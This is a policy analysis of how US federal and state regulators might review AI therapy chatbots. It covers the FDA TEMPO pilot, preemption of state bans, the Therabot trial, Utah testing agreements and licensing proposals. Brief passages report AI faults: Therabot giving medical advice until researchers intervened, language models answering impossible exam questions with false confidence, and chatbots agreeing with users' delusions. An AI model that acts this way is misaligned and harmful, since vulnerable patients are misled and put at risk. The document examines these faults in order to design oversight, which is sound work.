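In August 2026 the FDA admitted two mental health products to a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real patients without first getting authorization. One is Unpacked, from the London company Limbic. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* describes it as an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. The therapy is by telephone and a clinician oversees it, according to MedTech Dive. The other product, from SonderMind,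 is an app for adults who are also in therapy or taking medication, but not for those who are suicidal, manic or psychotic.

When the FDA admits a participant to the pilot, it decides not to enforce certain rules. It has not yet evaluated whether the products work, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). Companies may also ask it not to enforce some informed consent obligations, and must later apply for authorization, as the law firm McDermott explains in *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*. The pilot's data should help find common problems, but without a comparison group they can't separate a product's effect from the improvement that many depressed people would make anyway.

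That month the agency also published a discussion paper on reviewing generative AI. Reviewers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its possible inputs and outputs, but a chatbot may have too many possible conversations for that to be practical. The FDA is considering a review "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

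Reviewers would first benchmark the product with standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety, then confirm its clinical performance in conditions closer to practice. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists some of the options, such as conversations with standardized patients (people trained to play a patient consistently). The evidence required could rise with the risk, which depends on how much the software does on its own and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. A chatbot that explains panic attacks would rank low on both, while one that treats severe depression on its own would rank near the top.

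Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possible pass marks from the paper: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician. Half of all clinicians perform below the median, so the second standard would already require more of a chatbot than licensing boards require of many therapists. That may be fair, since a chatbot's faults can affect far more people than a therapist's.

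None of this is policy yet. The FDA's page on its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years, and notes that the discussion paper doesn't settle which AI functions count as devices. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. But Moen found no publication date for planned guidance on the clinical evidence that digital mental health treatments need.

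### Would clearance override a state's ban?

Federal law bars states from setting safety or effectiveness requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. If the FDA cleared a depression chatbot and its maker wanted to sell it in Illinois, the company could argue that the state sets such a requirement by requiring a licensed professional to conduct the therapy.

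The argument's strength depends on how the product reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance did not block an injured patient's claims under state law, largely because that process compares a device with an older one and sets few requirements of its own. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that premarket approval did block such claims, because the FDA had reviewed the safety of that particular device in detail. Both cases were about lawsuits, but the same clause covers state statutes. The clause would probably do little to shield a chatbot that the FDA cleared the way it cleared Motivista.

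Illinois could also answer that its act is a rule about who may conduct therapy, with or without software. Under the FDA's own regulations, the clause does not displace state licensing rules for the healing arts. The company would reply that such a rule amounts to a ban on the product when the product conducts the therapy.

Courts have reached different results on whether states can restrict drugs that the FDA has approved. In 2014 a federal judge stopped Massachusetts from banning Zohydro, an approved opioid. In *GenBioPro v. Raynes* (2025), the Fourth Circuit let West Virginia keep an abortion law that sharply restricts the use of an approved abortion drug. Neither case involved the device clause, so they are only rough guides. Under current law, a 510(k) clearance probably would not override the Illinois act, but premarket approval would give the company a serious argument that it does.

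Rhode Island's exemption for FDA-cleared tools avoids most of this dispute. Products in the TEMPO pilot don't qualify because the FDA hasn't cleared them. Maine exempts AI that the federal health department or its Medicare agency has authorized, so a company there might argue that taking part in a Medicare payment program counts as authorization. In Illinois, Unpacked looks unlawful even with a clinician involved, because the AI holds the therapeutic conversation.

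A company that won this argument might gain protection from lawsuits as well as access to Illinois. The federal clause that could override a state ban can also block claims by injured users, as it did in *Riegel*. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, similarly warned at the FDA hearing that companies might shield themselves behind an authorization. Legislators who want states to defer to the FDA should therefore decide separately whether injured people can still sue.

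### What the trials have tested

The best-known evidence for AI therapy concerns Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth. Its developers first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but the models gave unsafe or ineffective answers. The developers then wrote their own examples of good therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues assigned 106 adults to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. All 210 had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder.

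Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. By eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for more than six hours on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist.

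*Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) gives the trial the top rating for evidence. That is reasonable for a randomized design, but someone deciding on approval would want stronger evidence. The comparison group was on a waiting list and knew they were getting no treatment, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the therapy and how much from attention or hope. In the main trial of Rejoyn, a depression app that the FDA cleared in 2024, people using a sham app also improved considerably, and the difference between the groups on the main measure narrowly missed statistical significance.

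Researchers also read Therabot's conversations in near real time. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example after it gave medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under human supervision, and it doesn't show how those 28 cases would have ended if no one had stepped in.

It was also too small to find rare harms. Even if none of the 106 users had suffered a particular serious harm, the true rate could still be nearly 3%, or about 2,800 people in an app with 100,000 users.

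Some trials have compared chatbots with other treatments. Jessica McFadyen and colleagues, several of them at Limbic, compared a generative AI app with a digital workbook of the same kind of therapy in 540 adults over six weeks. People used the app more, but symptoms improved about equally in the two groups. In Liana Spytska's 2025 study of 104 women in Ukrainian war zones, anxiety scores fell by 30% to 35% with a chatbot and by 45% to 50% with a psychologist. The chatbot could still be useful where there are no psychologists. Hull and colleagues later reported that 305 users of Ash improved over ten weeks, but that study had no comparison group.

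The evidence so far supports cautious use by adults with milder problems better than it supports leaving a severely depressed person alone with a chatbot for a year. It also comes from tests of particular versions, most of them older than the models companies use now. Jacobson told Newsday that larger studies were needed.

### Utah's testing agreements

Utah lets companies collect more evidence through tests supervised by the state. Under its 2024 AI law, a company can negotiate a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The agreement limits the size of the test, specifies what the company must monitor, and can lower fines or give the company time to fix a violation. As first enacted, the law allowed agreements of up to 12 months, with one extension. The state has to accept a company's plan before an agreement takes effect, whereas a company gets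 Utah's affirmative defense by filing a policy.

The first agreement was with ElizaChat, the developer of a mental health app for teenagers. In January 2026 the state announced another with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Under that plan, physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI handled that class alone. According to Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, the virtual clinic Legion Health planned a Utah pilot in which AI would renew some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients.

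Reviewing every renewal at first and fewer later is a sensible way to introduce software, and similar to how trainees become therapists. But 250 reviews will reliably find only common errors. If the AI made a particular mistake once in 500 renewals, there would be about a 60% chance that it never appeared in those reviews. Renewing a stable patient's prescription is also a much narrower task than therapy, so success in these pilots would be weak evidence for letting a chatbot treat depression.

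An agreement relaxes only Utah's law. It can't replace FDA clearance for a device, and it gives the company no rights in Nevada. ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, has asked the FDA for testing programs that federal and state regulators would run together (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

### Proposals to license clinical AI

In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, Bressman and colleagues went further and proposed licensing the AI much as states license clinicians. Dattani's *From Software to Practitioner* (2025) explains their argument that device rules don't suit systems with such broad abilities. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes how the work would be divided. A new federal board would run the system. The FDA could assess products before release, so that developers wouldn't have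 to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle ongoing oversight and discipline.

Patel and Blumenthal have proposed something similar, though they don't call it regulation. According to RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*, they would require clinical AI to go through preparation, evaluation and lifelong professional oversight like a clinician's.

The strongest argument for these proposals is that nobody can test a person or a chatbot on everything they might say. Medicine has long accepted this about people, so examiners test a sample of what candidates know, supervisors then watch them practice, and a board can still revoke their licenses decades later. A single review before sale suits a blood pressure cuff better than a system whose answers vary and whose maker keeps changing it. A license could also start narrow. It might first let a chatbot help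 adults with mild anxiety under supervision, and allow more difficult work only after the chatbot had done that well.

One objection is that passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for software than for a person. Examiners can assume that a person who knows a lot about drugs will also notice when a question makes no sense. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the FDA's committee that language models had outperformed physicians on licensing exams but failed to recognize impossible questions, while sounding confident. Newer models may have improved, but an exam written for people wouldn't show whether they had.

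It is also unclear who would hold the license. One company may train the model, another may turn it into a therapy app, and a clinic may offer it to patients. An editorial published with the Bressman proposal, excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, raised this problem and the shortage of regulators with the right expertise. Some state boards already take years to investigate a nurse, and they would need engineers to investigate a chatbot.

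The word "license" could also mislead people. Clients can take a therapist's license as a sign that the therapist has something to lose, but a chatbot loses nothing when a state suspends its license. An advertisement for a "licensed AI therapist" would therefore be misleading, even though it would be accurate under this system. States could adopt supervised practice and regular re-examination under another name and hold the company responsible.

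### If states recognized one another's reviews

No group of states recognizes another's approval of therapy chatbots, and none appears to have proposed it. The therapist compacts suggest how it could work:

1. **Review.** A company applies to one member state, which tests a particular version for stated uses, such as mild anxiety in adults.
2. **Recognition.** The other members allow that version for those uses without repeating the review.
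3. **Incident reports.** The company reports serious harm and near misses to a shared database, where states also enter complaints.
4. **Suspension.** Any member can stop the product within its borders. The others get an alert, and the reviewing state has to investigate.

Some of the parts exist already, and others have proposed more of them. The last column is inference from the therapist compacts.

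| Part | Exists now | Proposed by others | Inferred from the compacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | FDA review of devices, with no standard test for AI therapy | Benchmarking and clinical confirmation (FDA discussion paper) | Every member accepts the same test |
| Reviewer | The FDA for devices; Utah for pilots in Utah | FDA assessment in place of 50 state reviews (Bressman and colleagues) | One state reviews for all members |
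| Incident reports | Device makers report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA | A national registry for AI mental health tools (speakers at the FDA hearing) | A state database that includes wellness products |
| Suspension | FDA recalls; each state's own enforcement | Discipline by state medical boards (Bressman and colleagues) | Any member suspends and alerts the rest |

Such an agreement couldn't exempt a device from federal review, but states could accept FDA clearance as the examination and focus on what happens afterward. The agreement would help most with wellness products, which usually have no outside reviewer. Illinois would have to change its law before joining, because recognition only helps states willing to allow the product.

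#### Writing an examination

Therapy chatbots have no equivalent of the common exam that psychologists take, but states could build one from simulated patients. For instance, a program could play someone whose delusion grows over twenty conversations, while clinicians grade the chatbot's responses. Two MIT speakers proposed part of this to the FDA's committee, asking it to make companies provide an interface for outsiders to test their models. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested reviewing the development team as well as transcripts.

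A chatbot can take such an exam thousands of times, which would show how much its answers vary. But if the questions leak, developers may train their models on them, perhaps by accident. States could keep the questions secret, as professional exams for people already do, and replace them often. They would also need to check that chatbots with high scores do better with real patients.

#### Software that changes

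An approval can go out of date as soon as the company updates its product. The FDA partly addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes its future changes and how it will test them. The agency reviews the plan along with the product, and changes within the plan need no new application. A group of states could copy this and require a new exam when the company replaces the underlying model.

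But the company may not control that model. Many apps rent one from a developer such as OpenAI, which can alter or retire it. In its paper, the FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could detect these changes, according to Covington. The agency also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it a file of information about a model. Such a file wouldn't authorize the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). States could require a contract that guarantees a fixed version and several months' notice before the developer retires it.

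People disagree about who should do the repeated testing. Jacobson told the committee that developers should do it and the FDA should audit how they do it. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with products that change constantly. Audits look more realistic, provided the auditors sometimes rerun the tests themselves. Slow reviews are dangerous too, because they may delay an update that fixes how the chatbot responds to suicidal users. The states could let companies release urgent safety fixes immediately and have them reviewed afterward.

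#### One fault, every user

If one state wrongly approved a chatbot, the mistake would affect every user in every member state. The simplest remedy is to release each version to a small group first. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 1,000, and the app has 100,000 users. A full release would harm about 100 people, while a trial release to 1,000 users would harm about one. But there is a 37% chance that the trial would harm nobody and the company would go ahead with the full release. The company should therefore also look for earlier warning signs, such as the chatbot agreeing with delusions in test conversations.

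Suspending a chatbot would also affect all its users at once. Colleagues can usually take on a suspended therapist's clients, but no clinic could take on 100,000 people overnight. The company could keep the last approved version ready and move users back to it. If that version is also dangerous, users would need referrals and a copy of their conversations.

Automatic suspension in every member state, like PSYPACT's for psychologists, would in one way make more sense for a chatbot, because the faulty software is the same everywhere. But one regulator's mistake would then make the chatbot unavailable in every member state. As a compromise, an emergency suspension could apply everywhere for two weeks, then lapse unless the reviewing state or a majority of members confirmed it.

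#### Choosing the easiest reviewer

A company can set up an office wherever it expects the easiest review, while a counselor must apply from the state where they live. States might compete for the company's fees and jobs. Europe has had this problem with medical devices, whose makers can choose among competing approval bodies. In 2012 Deborah Cohen reported in the *BMJ* that journalists posing as the makers of a hip implant modeled on one already recalled had found a body willing to approve it.

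The states could remove the choice by assigning reviewers in rotation. Similarly, a European Medicines Agency committee appoints the national experts who lead the reviews of many new drugs. A second state could also repeat part of the exam for the most widely used products. The fee should be the same in every state, and the company should pay it before the review begins, with no refund if the product fails.
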